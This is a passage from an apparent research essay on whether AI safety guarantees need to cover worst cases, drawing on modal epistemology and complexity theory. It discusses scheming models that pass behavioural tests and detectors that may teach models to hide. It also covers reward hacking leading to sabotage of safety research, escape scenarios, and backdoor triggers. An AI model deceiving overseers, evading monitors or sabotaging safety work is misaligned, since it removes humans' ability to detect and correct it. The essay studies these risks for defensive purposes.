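In the opening example, r was 1. If the hostile system recognized only one disastrous action in a hundred, its chance of success would fall from 99.995 percent to about 10 percent. If its ten million actions were trivial variations on 1,000 actions, the chance would be about 0.1 percent even with perfect recognition.

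Some cases remain out of reach for any realistic searcher. Ten million guesses at a 256-bit key succeed with probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰. No opponent can aim a stray particle at a chosen memory cell either, so a guarantee can treat those faults as random. (It can't do the same for Rowhammer attacks.)

A searcher can also find more than the number of options it examines would suggest. A thief who understands cameras doesn't try plans at random, and a capable AI system could work out a plan that random sampling would almost never find. The admissible set should therefore depend on what the opponent knows and can compute, as it does in cryptography.

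If nothing is searching for a system's bad inputs, the system can have many of them and still be safe enough. Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that image classifiers misread some pictures that would never fool a person, yet may be reliable enough for real use. Similarly, an AI needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it receives, and those depend on who is choosing them. People will rarely design pictures to fool a classifier that sorts holiday photographs, but they might for one that screens luggage.

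### Does every deployment become a worst case?

Yao argues that worst-case analysis is right for any highly capable AI, because such systems are by definition powerful optimizers. When their objectives are misaligned, Yao says, they seek out edge cases, "effectively turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario".

The argument depends mostly on the condition that the system's objectives are misaligned. A capable system whose objectives match its users' also searches hard, but for actions they would approve of, and its capability helps it avoid disasters. Yao doesn't show that every deployment involves a misaligned system, and the theorems can't show it either, because Yao assumes from the start that a system must be safe on every possible input.

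Even a misaligned system can't bring about every case. Yao describes such a system as "intelligently searching for inputs", but in Yao's definitions a policy receives inputs and chooses only outputs. An unsafe input therefore matters only if someone supplies it or the system can cause it. An agent that runs a company for a year can cause far more situations than a program that answers one question and stops.

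Finding an unsafe input can also take too much computation. In Yao's hardness proof, finding an unsafe input means finding an assignment that makes a logical formula false. If no efficient method does this for an auditor, none does it for the AI system either. (The system might still have an advantage if it had planted the unsafe input itself.)

Yao is right that greater capability makes a misaligned system more dangerous, because it can do more harm and is better at finding opportunities to do it. But this supports a narrower claim, that a developer who deploys a misaligned system should assume that the worst outcome the system can find and bring about will happen.

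### When nobody knows whether the AI is aligned

A developer may not know whether a system is an opponent. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models this problem with a designer who decides which patients receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0.

The designer knows that 40 percent of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. Without further information, it's best to treat nobody, because treating everyone would be worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per patient. The designer can give an AI some attribute that divides the patients into two groups, one with 40 percent of them and the other with 60 percent. The AI reports how many patients in each group need treatment, and the designer treats any group in which at least half need it.

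In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and an aligned AI reports this, for a payoff of 0.4. In the worst case, the groups are the same, but a misaligned AI reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so this lie is consistent with everything the designer knows. The designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, for a payoff of −0.6.

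A cautious designer can choose an attribute that singles out just under 20 percent of patients. The AI can no longer get the larger group treated, since it would have to report that at least half of that group, or more than 40 percent of all patients, need treatment. At most, it can get the smaller group treated, rightly or wrongly, so the payoff lies between about −0.2 and 0.2.

Fudenberg and Liang then weight the worst and best cases. One interpretation of the weight on the worst case is the probability that the AI is misaligned, which gives these average payoffs:

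| Information given to the AI | Best case | Worst case | 10% misaligned | 40% misaligned | 60% misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute splitting patients 40/60 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Attribute splitting patients about 20/80 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designer should trust the AI fully if the weight on the worst case is below one third, limit its influence if the weight is between one third and one half, and ignore the AI if the weight is above one half. If fewer than one third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, the designer should switch directly from trusting the AI fully to ignoring it when the weight reaches one half.

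A designer can also set a firm limit on the harm. If 30 percent of patients need treatment and the designer will accept mistreating at most 10 percent, the AI should receive only attributes that single out at most 10 percent of patients. It can't get the others treated without contradicting the known figure of 30 percent. If that figure is right, the limit holds no matter how clever the AI is or how likely it is to be misaligned.

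The threshold of one half comes from assuming that a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good. If it did 99 times as much harm, and few patients in the population needed treatment, letting the AI decide about a small group would be worthwhile only if the chance of misalignment were below 1 percent. For catastrophic harms the threshold would be even lower, so a developer could reasonably plan for an opponent even when there probably isn't one.

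Fudenberg and Liang's model makes two simplifications that matter for AI. It includes only AIs that are completely aligned or completely misaligned, and the designer makes a single decision. A real developer can watch how a system behaves over many decisions. This might reveal a misaligned system, but it also gives the system time to earn trust.

### Evidence about whether anything is searching

It is usually clear whether people are searching for the bad cases. Users routinely try to get around a public chatbot's safeguards, so a guarantee for the chatbot has to cover any input they can find, regardless of the model's goals. Fewer people could attack a pump controller on a private network.

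It's much harder to tell whether the model itself is searching. One clue is whether its mistakes have a common direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have high bias. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions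 was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the pursuit of a misaligned goal. If so, average-case methods would cover much of the risk. Averaging several answers would also help, since it reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. It had no effect on bias, so it wouldn't help against copies of a model that all pursued the same wrong goal.

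But a model whose errors are mostly random can still have a dangerous aim. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 10⁻³ and a bias of 10⁻⁶, which could still pursue goals contrary to people's interests. Suppose a model makes random errors of 0.01 on each of a million ordinary tasks, and an error of 1 on a single task where it deliberately causes a disaster. Variance then accounts for 10,000/10,001, or 99.99 percent, of its total error. The critique also objects that the Hot Mess paper more or less assumes that models don't deceive their developers. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle whether the paper's conclusion is true. Hägele and colleagues themselves say that their tasks had well-specified goals, and that bias could dominate where the training objective is wrong.

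A more direct test is to fix some known flaws and measure how the failure rate changes. If failures are accidents and the flaws are equally common, fixing nine tenths of the flaws should prevent about nine tenths of the failures. If the system is choosing among the flaws, its failures should shift to the remaining flaws. The test works only on a system that misbehaves while people are watching.

Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, treats that limitation as the hardest part of the problem. A scheming AI, one that misleads its developers as part of a plan to gain power, tries to behave just like a safe one. If it succeeds, both kinds pass every behavioural test, so passing gives no evidence about which kind an AI is. Not every flawed AI is a schemer. One that only wants a high reward on its current task isn't, by default, trying to make safety research fail, although Carlsmith thinks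 the distinction isn't always clear.

Carlsmith suggests studying the ingredients of scheming separately, such as whether a model understands its situation and whether it has goals that extend beyond the current task. Researchers can also build models that scheme on purpose and test whether their methods detect the scheming. Tools that show what happens inside a network could help most, because they don't rely on the model's behaviour. If this evidence ruled out scheming, researchers would still face the problem Carlsmith calls non-adversarial generalization. A model that behaves well in safe tests might still behave badly in new situations, but it wouldn't be hiding the problem.

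Developers who use such evidence can end up searching for the bad cases themselves. Carlsmith warns that training a model until a detector finds no scheming may only teach it to hide better, and that using the detector only to check finished models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose 1 percent of training runs produce a safe model and the rest produce schemers. The detector passes every safe model and catches 99 percent of schemers. A developer who repeats the training until a model passes will still end up with a schemer about half the time.

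## How anyone could know what is possible

Before a developer can cover every possible case, somebody has to judge which imagined failures are possible. In 2021 Christiano described how he does this for AI training methods. He rejects a method if he can tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment, meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He then looks for a method that avoids the failure in that story, and for a new story in which that method fails. ARC's game between a builder and a breaker works the same way.

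Christiano calls a story "plausible" if he sees no contradiction between it and anything he knows about the real world. This is a kind of epistemic possibility, since it depends on what he knows. A story that breaks an unfamiliar law of physics stays plausible until someone notices, and a physicist can reject stories that a programmer has to accept. If every method he can think of fails in some plausible story, Christiano may add an assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. The assumption then becomes part of T, the set of statements that the guarantee relies on.

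A commenter worried that this standard would reject every method. Someone can always say that the model learned a rule that works in every circumstance the designers considered but leads to disaster in one they overlooked, and nothing anyone knows contradicts this. Christiano replied that he starts from stories like that one, but then tries to specify what the model learned and why it would do harm. Sometimes the details conflict, and he drops the story. He can't fill in every detail of a large network, so at some point he has to judge whether a story is plausible enough, and he accepts that this takes discretion.

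His standard is therefore narrower than epistemic possibility. It covers only failures that somebody has described in reasonable detail, while epistemic possibility also includes undescribed failures that nobody can rule out.

### A simulation that would have to contain itself

Christiano uses his most exotic example against a method called imitative generalization. An AI trained to predict video might use a model of the world that nobody can understand. Imitative generalization instead searches for a model that people can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants, and use to predict the same video. The hope is that people could then use this model to tell whether someone had hacked the camera.

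In the story, the AI learns to simulate the world atom by atom. It predicts the video by finding the simulated computer that stores the recording and reading off the bits, so it never has to work out which atoms make up a person or a diamond. Any model that lets people predict the video equally well must then include all the atomic facts. Adding a statement of which atoms make up the diamond would lengthen the model without improving its predictions. If that statement takes 30 bits and each bit halves a model's prior weight, the search gives the model without it about a billion times more weight. People would end up with a model that predicts the video but gives them no way to find the diamond.

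When Christiano looked more closely, he found that the story was inconsistent, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. Suppose it takes n bits to describe the exact state of that computer and another m bits to describe its surroundings. A fully detailed simulation has to distinguish 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ states, but the computer has only 2ⁿ states to represent them.

This rules out only the literal version. A real AI would have to use shortcuts for some parts of the world, but its concepts could still be at a lower level than human ones, or alien. The search could then leave out any translation into human concepts for the same reason as before. Christiano thinks this revised story could probably happen. Finding a contradiction in one story therefore does little to defend a training method unless the same contradiction appears in similar stories.

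### What conceiving of a failure shows

Philosophers have long argued about whether being able to conceive of something shows that it is possible. *The Epistemology of Modality* (Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, 2021) surveys the main positions. One of the best known is David Chalmers's, which distinguishes several kinds of conceivability.

A claim is *prima facie* conceivable if it seems conceivable at first, and *ideally* conceivable if better reasoning would never overturn that judgement. The atom-by-atom story was prima facie conceivable but not ideally conceivable, because further reasoning revealed a contradiction.

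Chalmers also distinguishes negative from positive conceivability. A claim is negatively conceivable if reasoning alone doesn't rule it out. It is positively conceivable if someone can coherently imagine, in enough detail, a situation in which it is true. The commenter's story about an overlooked circumstance is only negatively conceivable, because it doesn't describe the circumstance. Christiano asks what the model learned and how this causes harm, which is closer to requiring positive conceivability.

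Chalmers holds that ideal, positive conceivability guarantees a kind of possibility. That would not be enough to show that a failure belongs in W, for two reasons. First, the guarantee covers only metaphysical possibility. Chalmers thinks it very implausible that conceivability guarantees physical possibility, since people can conceive of an object moving faster than light. A developer who wants to cover only what physics or the regularities of learning allow therefore needs evidence from physics or experiments.

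The second reason is that people may never satisfy the ideal. Mallozzi and colleagues list whether they can among the main questions for Chalmers's account. A researcher can report that a story still seems coherent after a month's thought, but can't rule out that better reasoning would find a contradiction.

Being unsure whether something must be true is even weaker evidence that it could be false than conceiving of it as false. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* presents an objection Antoine Arnauld made to Descartes. Someone may be certain that a triangle has a right angle, yet doubt that the square on its longest side equals the squares on the other two. Their doubt doesn't show that a right-angled triangle could lack this property, because none could. Similarly, a developer may understand a training method well and still doubt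 that it always produces an honest model. That doubt shows that the developer lacks a proof of honesty, but it leaves open whether the method can ever produce a dishonest model.

### Impossibilities that only observation reveals

Some impossible stories would survive any amount of reasoning, because they conflict with facts that people can learn only by looking. Kripke's standard example concerns the names Hesperus, for a bright object in the evening sky, and Phosphorus, for one in the morning sky. The argument has three steps:

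1. If Hesperus is Phosphorus, then Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus.
2. Hesperus is Phosphorus, since both are the planet Venus.
3. So Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus.

Kripke thought philosophical reasoning was enough for the first step. The second step required astronomy, so nobody could have reached the conclusion without observation. People who hadn't heard of the discovery could easily conceive of one object existing without the other.

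Suppose an AI company plans to load a file called Backup if an attacker corrupts Main, the file that holds its safety monitor's weights. The engineers can imagine Main being corrupted while Backup survives. But an administrator once saved disk space by making both names refer to a single file, so corrupting Main while leaving Backup intact is impossible, just as it is impossible to destroy Hesperus and spare Phosphorus, since both are Venus. The engineers could discover this quickly by looking at the disk, but not by thinking harder about the plan.

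Chalmers deals with such cases by distinguishing *primary* from *secondary* conceivability. Primary conceivability concerns how the world might turn out to be, as far as we can tell by reasoning alone. Secondary conceivability concerns how things could have been, given how the world actually is. The engineers' rescue is conceivable only in the primary sense.

The example also shows that wrongly judging something possible can be dangerous. In Christiano's method, accepting an impossible failure story only leads researchers to reject a training method that might have worked. But safety plans also rely on claims that something can happen, such as that engineers can restore a monitor or shut down a system. If the engineers can't actually do this, the system is less safe than it seems.

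### Imagination as fallible evidence

Stephen Yablo defends a weaker view than Chalmers does. On his account, a claim is conceivable for someone who can imagine a world that they take to make it true, and this gives them some evidence that it is possible. Later discoveries can overturn that evidence, as they can overturn the evidence of the senses. But Yablo concedes that people understand how perceptual errors arise much better than they understand errors about what is possible.

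In the SmartVault example, someone can imagine a thief placing a screen in front of the camera and taking the diamond while the screen shows a picture of it. The details fit together, which seems to be a reason to take the failure seriously before anybody has tried it. An engineer could still rule it out by showing that no screen fits between the camera and its housing.

Peter van Inwagen accepts Yablo's basic approach but doubts that people can use it for possibilities far from ordinary life. He agrees that we can know that a table could have stood two feet to the left, or that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes, but he denies that we can know whether iron could be transparent. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri quote his reason in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*. Someone who pictures a physicist accepting a Nobel Prize for transparent iron and holding up something that looks like glass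 has imagined a ceremony, but not how iron atoms could let light through. Imagining that would take the kind of structural detail that condensed-matter physicists work with. Van Inwagen also compares judgements about what is possible to vision, which becomes less reliable as objects get further away.

Stories about very capable AI can go wrong in the same way. Suppose someone imagines a news report that an AI has persuaded every engineer at its company to release it. They may picture the newsreader and the empty offices without picturing any message that would have persuaded a suspicious engineer. If so, they have imagined a report of the failure but not the failure itself. Christiano's practice of adding detail is a good response to this problem, though he can never add every detail.

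*Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* objects that van Inwagen's demand for detail would also undermine everyday claims. People say that a table could have stood two feet to the left without working out what its molecules would have been doing. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object that van Inwagen's argument treats "it is possible that p" as meaning that p is true in some possible world, and they don't think it's obvious that there are any such worlds. They still defend a weaker thesis that supports his advice to be wary of arguments that depend on remote possibilities.

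That advice is easy to misapply to AI. Someone whose philosophical argument relies on a possibility has to know that the case is possible, whereas a developer giving a worst-case guarantee has to know that every case outside W is impossible, or at least unlikely enough to leave out. If van Inwagen is right, people often can't tell whether a remote case is possible, so a developer can't use his doubts as grounds for dismissing one.

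### Supposing that the failure had happened

Timothy Williamson thinks that people learn what is possible through the ordinary skill of judging what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose a rock slides down a mountain and stops in a bush. You imagine the slope without the bush, picture the rock bouncing on, and conclude that it would have ended up in the lake. Williamson applies the same skill to possibility with the formula

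◇A if and only if ¬(A □→ ⊥).

Here ◇A means that A is possible, □→ means "if the first were true, the second would be", and ⊥ is a contradiction. So A is possible if no contradiction would follow from supposing it.

Christiano treated the atom-by-atom story in much this way. He supposed that a computer was running the simulation, worked out what the simulation would have to contain, and reached a contradiction. The repaired story hasn't led to one so far. But the formula requires that no contradiction follows, and failing to find one doesn't prove that.

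The result also depends on what people keep fixed when they imagine the change. In the mountain example, we remove the bush but keep the slope and the lake, and we don't put another obstacle in the bush's place. Suppose an engineer asks whether an AI would have copied its weights to an outside server if its monitor had been off, and imagines the firewall blocking the transfer. If the monitor and the firewall share a power supply, whatever turned off the monitor might have turned off the firewall too.

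Williamson relies on people's general sense of how nature works to decide what to keep fixed. Mallozzi and colleagues report the complaint that he doesn't say exactly what this sense includes or why it is correct. The complaint matters more for AI than for rocks, because people have watched many objects roll downhill but nobody has watched a system much more capable than any human try to escape a data centre.

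Another objection is that this kind of reasoning shows only what the laws of nature allow, not what is metaphysically possible. Roca-Royes (2011) likewise argues in *Modal Knowledge and Counterfactual Knowledge* that knowing what would have happened doesn't explain knowledge of possibility in general. This hardly matters for AI safety, because developers usually want to know what the laws of nature allow.

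Williamson's account also counts every conditional with an impossible first part as true, which has an odd consequence for failure stories. If a model can't possibly simulate its own computer atom by atom, then "if the model simulated its own computer atom by atom, it would deceive us" is true, but so is "if the model simulated its own computer atom by atom, it would be honest". Some philosophers hold that such conditionals can be false. On either view, someone who tells a failure story has to argue that its starting point is possible, as well as show that disaster would follow from it.

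### Learning from similar systems

The easiest way to show that something is possible is to find a case where it happened. Sonia Roca-Royes extends this idea to things that haven't happened yet. She knows that the wooden table in her office can break because another table just like it, which she once had, broke. Roca-Royes (2023) explains in *Inductive Knowability of the Modal* that people similarly know they could survive a six-hour cardiac arrest because someone else has.

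The inference relies on the uniformity of nature. If two things are alike in the relevant respects, what happened to one shows what could happen to the other. Roca-Royes calls a relevant respect an *epistemic anchor*. For the tables, the anchor is that they are made of wood in a similar way. In sound uses of the method, the thing has the anchoring property before the possible event would occur.

Anthropic's study of reward hacking provides this sort of evidence. A model learned to cheat on programming tests and then tried to sabotage safety research. A developer who trains a similar model on similar tasks can infer that it might do the same, without imagining in detail how the sabotage would arise. The training tasks are a reasonable basis for this inference because the model receives them before the sabotage.

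But it is hard to know which similarities matter. In that study, a single sentence in the prompt changed the result. *Distinguishing different kinds of similarity is essential to understanding learning by analogy* suggests that defenders of similarity accounts should either explain how people know which underlying relations matter or show why people don't need to know them explicitly. Engineers can partly work out which similarities matter by varying one feature at a time, as Anthropic's researchers did with the prompt.

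Roca-Royes accepts that her method leaves some questions undecided. It can't settle whether transparent iron is possible, because nobody has the right kind of known case to compare it with. A system far more capable than any existing one raises a similar problem, because nobody knows whether today's models resemble it in the ways that matter. The method is also much better at showing that a failure is possible than at ruling one out. Each new incident can add cases to W, but good behavior in a thousand models doesn't show that the next one can't fail.

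Some of these limits will change as evidence accumulates. Researchers can build small systems with a suspected flaw and see what happens, which gives them a real case to compare later systems with. This is safer than waiting for an accident, but it works only for flaws that somebody has thought of or that turn up by chance.

### Failures that nobody has imagined

So far, most of the mistakes have involved stories that seem possible but aren't. The opposite mistake is to overlook a possible failure because nobody has imagined it. Being unable to imagine something is poor evidence that it can't happen. George Berkeley found it inconceivable that a tree could exist without anyone perceiving it and concluded that no tree could, but few philosophers have accepted his conclusion.

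Most programmers would not have thought of the Rowhammer attack on computer memory before researchers published it in 2014, though it was already physically possible. It was also epistemically possible for them, meaning that nothing they knew ruled it out. But a method that checked only the stories they could list would have missed it.

Christiano's target has the same limitation. He estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding an alignment strategy that looks as if it works, meaning that researchers can't tell a plausible story of how it leads to egregious misalignment. Another commenter pointed out that such a story could exist even if researchers can't find it. Christiano replied that the difference won't matter until researchers have an algorithm they can't break, which he thought was a long way off. At that point, he said, they should try to explain why nobody can find a failure story.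 He expected at best some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to break the method, rather than a proof of safety.

How reassuring would those years be? Suppose a researcher starts with these probabilities for a new method:

| Hypothesis | At the start | After ten years without a story |
|---|---|---|
| No fatal flaw | 50% | 78% |
| A flaw that people could think of | 40% | 7% |
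| A flaw that nobody could think of | 10% | 16% |

The second column assumes that, if there is a flaw people could think of, each year of work has a 20 percent chance of finding it. Ten years without finding one make such a flaw much less likely, but they make a flaw no one could think of more likely. Even an endless search that found nothing would raise the probability of "no fatal flaw" only to 83 percent. The starting numbers are invented, but any researcher who takes unimaginable flaws seriously will face a ceiling below 100 percent.

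Roca-Royes distinguishes between failing to learn something because the method is wrong and failing because it isn't true. She can't learn the colour of the dots on her phone's screen by smelling them. She also can't learn by looking that they are blue, but only because they are red. If they were blue, looking would tell her. Years without a failure story are good evidence of safety only if the search, like looking, would probably have found a flaw if there was one. The search can't find flaws that no one can think of, just as smell can't detect colour. Experiments can help, because a network may fail in a way that nobody predicted, and Christiano gives this as one reason for doing empirical work alongside theory.

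According to Christiano, cryptographers also began with informal stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at precise definitions. Suppose a general encrypts "attack" in the same way every time. An eavesdropper who can't read the message can still see that today's order is the same as yesterday's. A definition of security that only forbids reading messages wouldn't rule this out. A later definition, semantic security, roughly requires that seeing the encrypted message doesn't help any efficient opponent work out anything about its contents. This covers the repeated order and many other attacks without anyone having to describe each one.

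Alignment doesn't yet have such a definition for "egregious misalignment" or "plausible story". Christiano thinks this is a real difference from most theoretical computer science, though usually one of degree. A theorist who claims that an algorithm is slow on some network can list every point and connection in it, whereas a story about the world always leaves out some of what happens.

### When a proof changes what is possible

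With a precise definition, a proof can rule out failures that nobody has thought of. It can also rule out a failure story that had seemed plausible for more than a century.

Suppose a program estimates how many prime numbers there are below x. A standard estimate is li(x), the area under the curve 1/ln t between 0 and x, with a suitable treatment of the point t = 1, where the curve is infinite. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every x of at least 2,657 the estimate is wrong by less than

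√x ln x / (8π).

There are about 1.1 × 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, and the bound on the error in estimating that number is about 3.7 × 10²⁰. The estimate is very accurate, but until recently the guarantee depended on an unproved assumption. A critic could say that the error might exceed the bound, and nobody could count that many primes to check or point to a contradiction in the critic's claim.

In November 2026, mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI. The critic's story is no longer epistemically possible for anyone who knows the proof and Schoenfeld's theorem. The proof didn't change the number of primes below 10⁴⁰, the program, or its error. The story had been mathematically impossible all along, even though it was easy to conceive.

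A developer who put the Riemann hypothesis into T in 2025 therefore had a sound guarantee, but couldn't have known it was sound. If the hypothesis had turned out to be false, the proof based on it would have guaranteed nothing, even if the program had been accurate for every x anyone had tried. The assumption that a short-key cipher has no feasible shortcut is still unproven, as the Riemann hypothesis was before November.

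## What complexity theory shows about worst, average and intermediate cases

Nobody has proved that short-key ciphers lack a feasible shortcut, because proving that no efficient program can solve a problem is extremely hard. The most famous open question of this kind is whether P equals NP. The usual definitions of P and NP cover every input, and computer scientists have learned a lot by asking what changes when a claim covers only some inputs.

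### P, NP and coNP

A yes-or-no problem is in P if some program answers it correctly on every input, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check that quickly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone with a list of 300 names can check its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

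A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. Whether a given network never produces a forbidden answer is such a problem, provided a program can quickly recognize forbidden answers, because a single input that leads to one proves "no". A "yes" may have no short proof, because it is a claim about every input. If every problem in coNP had short certificates for "yes", NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP equals coNP, and therefore also doubt that P equals NP, since the second equality would imply the first.

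### Where P versus NP stands

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by people or machines. A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every setting of a neural network's weights, and he sees no good approach. A commenter replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months. People might once have had the same doubts about Kepler's conjecture on packing spheres, whose proof had to rule out every denser arrangement.

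Two recent results have moved opinion slightly. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. By the hypothesis, every algorithm for it needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly

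2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

which eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every positive c.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proofs concern the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries that resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix by addition and multiplication takes at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations, which grows faster than any power of n (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026).

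In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that the first result lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent and the second raised it to 96.

We can infer little from either theorem about problems of ordinary size. If the hidden constant in Anthropic's bound were 1, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix would need at least about three million operations, which a laptop does in well under a second. The algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis is even more extreme. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that its fastest version tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, whereas the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

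The hypothesis is therefore false, but this algorithm saves no time on any formula that a computer could store. A developer who had included the hypothesis in T, the set of statements a guarantee relies on, would have a false premise. But if the guarantee only needed 3-SAT to be slow to solve for formulas that fit in a computer, this refutation would give no reason to doubt the guarantee. Premises about feasible computation should therefore specify the input sizes they cover.

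P versus NP could have the same gap between theory and practice. Fortnow points out that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or differ from NP while existing programs solve nearly every instance that people care about. People now rarely meet an unsolvable instance of an NP-complete problem (one of the hardest in NP) unless they look for one, he writes in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), but an opponent may well do so.

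### Levin's theory of the average case

In 1986 Leonid Levin proposed a theory of problems that are hard on average. He paired each problem with a distribution over its inputs, then had to define what it means for a program to be fast on average. Mean running time doesn't work well as a definition, because squaring a program's running time, which theorists usually treat as harmless, can make a small mean exponential. Suppose a program takes n steps on every input of n bits except one, which takes 2ⁿ. If all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely, the mean is about n + 1. On a simpler kind of computer that squares the program's running time, the slow input alone adds 2²ⁿ/2ⁿ = 2ⁿ steps to the mean.

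Levin instead calls a program with running time T fast on average if, for some ε > 0, the mean of T^ε is at most proportional to n. In the example, ε = ½ cancels the squaring.

By Markov's inequality, the chance that such a program needs more than t steps is then at most

Cn / t^ε

for some constant C. With ε = ½, a time limit a million times longer makes the bound on the chance of running out of time 1,000 times smaller. So nobody has to decide in advance which inputs are too rare to count. A developer can choose an acceptable failure rate and see how much computation it takes. A similar formula for safety would be very useful, but it would need a way for extra effort to fix a bad case, as extra time does here.

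Levin also found a problem in NP that is as hard on average as any other, as long as a program can quickly calculate the distributions' cumulative probabilities. The universal prior, under which the average case is as bad as the worst case, doesn't meet this condition.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Average-case hardness doesn't by itself guarantee a secure cipher. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds consistent with what theorists could prove, and imagined a schoolteacher in each trying to stump the young Carl Friedrich Gauss. The teacher must be able to show the class a correct answer afterwards.

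| World | What is true there | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Nothing, because Gauss can find any answer that the class can check |
| Heuristica | NP problems can be hard, but are easy on average | Find a hard problem only by spending about as long as Gauss needs to solve it |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | Quickly set a problem that Gauss can't solve, but not know the answer either |
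| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Set a problem that Gauss can't solve and know the answer |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Agree on the answer with another pupil while Gauss listens |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on a random output. Most cryptographers think we live in Cryptomania, but nobody has proved it, and a proof that P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. Fortnow thinks we are approaching a mixture he calls "Optiland", in which people get most of the practical benefits of P = NP and keep cryptography (Computational Complexity, *Another Step Towards Optiland*, 2026).

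The worlds differ in who can produce a hard case, which affects what an auditor of AI systems can achieve. Suppose a supplier picks a random string x, computes y = f(x) with a one-way function f, and builds a program that misbehaves only on inputs that f maps to y. The supplier knows one such input, x, but an auditor may be unable to find any, even after reading the whole program.

In Heuristica, the auditor could find such inputs for nearly all programs that an efficient process generates, including this supplier's, so a guarantee that left out the rare hard instances would lose little. In Minicrypt or Cryptomania, opponents can create hard instances whenever they like, so a guarantee meant to hold against opponents has to cover them.

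### Smoothed analysis

Worst-case analysis can also be too pessimistic. George Dantzig's simplex method, invented in 1947, finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints, such as the cheapest mix of fuels that meets several limits. The allowed plans form a many-sided solid. The method moves from corner to corner along the edges, improving the plan each time, and usually finishes quickly.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built a slightly squashed cube on which a standard version of the simplex method visits every corner. With 50 variables there are 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵, and visiting them all at a million corners a second would take about 36 years.

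Averaging over random problems would hide these cases, but real problems aren't random. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng found a compromise in 2001. They let an opponent choose the problem and then add a little random noise to every number in it. If T(x) is the running time on problem x, scaled to a standard size, the smoothed running time is

max over x of E_g[T(x + σg)],

where g is normally distributed noise and σ sets its strength. With σ at zero this is the worst case, and as σ grows it approaches an average over random problems. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method it is at most polynomial in the number of variables, the number of constraints and 1/σ.

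A simpler program shows why noise helps. Its input is a number between 0 and 1. It takes a trillion steps on inputs in a window 10⁻¹² wide and 100 steps on all others. An opponent aims at the window, but noise then moves the input to a random place in an interval 0.001 wide. The input lands in the window with probability 10⁻⁹, so the expected running time is about 100 + 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,100 steps. If the interval is only 10⁻⁶ wide, the expected time is about a million steps. If the window is 0.01 wide, an opponent who aims at its centre can always force a trillion steps.

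Noise therefore protects against isolated bad cases but not against large clusters of them. Suppose a chatbot misbehaves only when a prompt contains one exact 40-character string. Using another program to reword every prompt would usually break up the string. But if the chatbot misbehaves whenever it infers from a prompt that the year is 2032, most reworded prompts would still trigger the misbehavior.

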